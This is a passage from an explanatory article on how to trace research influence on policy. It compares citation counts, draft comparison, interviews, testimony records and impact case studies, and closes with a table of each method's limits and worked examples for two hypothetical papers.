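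The choice of time window affects citation counts. Szomszor and Adie found that policy documents cite research that is about ten years old on average. But citations to papers from 2005 peaked after seven years, while those to papers from 2015 peaked after two. They think the difference may be due to the database's growth, so even comparing two papers over equal periods can favour the newer one.

Under every rule, paper B scores the same as a paper nobody read, even though it is the only one of the three that definitely supplied wording for a law. Statutes rarely have footnotes, so the database has no reference to find.

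### Other ways to trace influence

Comparing drafts can show where wording came from. A researcher collects dated versions of a bill, finds when a clause first appeared and searches earlier documents for the same unusual phrases. Unless the law credits its source, as California's SB 53 does, the shared wording may come from a third text. The method also misses ideas that a drafter reworded.

Interviews can reveal advice that officials never wrote down and why they rejected an alternative. But people misremember, and both officials and researchers may overstate their own contribution. It helps to ask several people separately, including opponents of the policy, and check their accounts against dated emails or drafts.

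Records of testimony and written comments show who reached officials and what they said, but not what the officials believed. They can also reveal unequal access. A study of British parliamentary committees, using data from 2013, found that academic witnesses came disproportionately from prestigious universities near London. A similar analysis by Overton in 2020 found much less bias. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy and found that businesses cited formal literature at no higher rate than other commenters.

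Impact case studies combine several kinds of evidence. In each case study for the 2014 assessment, a British university had four pages to explain how its research had made a difference and could cite up to six publications. A case study can therefore describe a chain of events that no citation count could show. But universities choose their successes and write the case studies to earn a good score, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often research fails to influence anyone.

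People disagree about whether stories or data on policy impact are scarcer. Adie (2020) argues in *Policy impact has too many stories and not enough data* that numbers can help to spot gaps and challenge bias in the stories. Jane Tinkler, of the London School of Economics, wants researchers to learn from case studies but also considers partial metrics better than none. Adie sells the data he recommends, but he is right that case studies alone can't show which universities or subjects officials overlook.

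Using the counts to award money would be riskier. According to Overton, experts consulted for a review by the funding body Research England liked policy citations because they would take little work to collect. But universities could raise their scores by asking friendly think tanks for more references, without changing any policy. Overton recommends using its data mainly to find interesting cases.

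| Method | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citation counts | People who write policy documents refer to the paper | The paper changed a decision |
| Comparing drafts | Two texts share wording, and one came first | The wording changed the outcome |
| Interviews | Officials say an idea influenced them, and explain how | Their memories are accurate |
| Testimony records | Officials received an argument by a certain date | They accepted it |
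| Impact case studies | A plausible chain connects the research to a decision | Research often has this effect |

For paper B, an investigator could show that the definition was missing from earlier versions of the bill, then ask the aide where it came from. If the aide named the paper, that would be good evidence of uptake despite the count of zero. For paper A, the investigator would have to read the 40 citing passages. If most cited the paper only for the number of AI accidents in a given year, they would be poor evidence that anyone had adopted its proposal.
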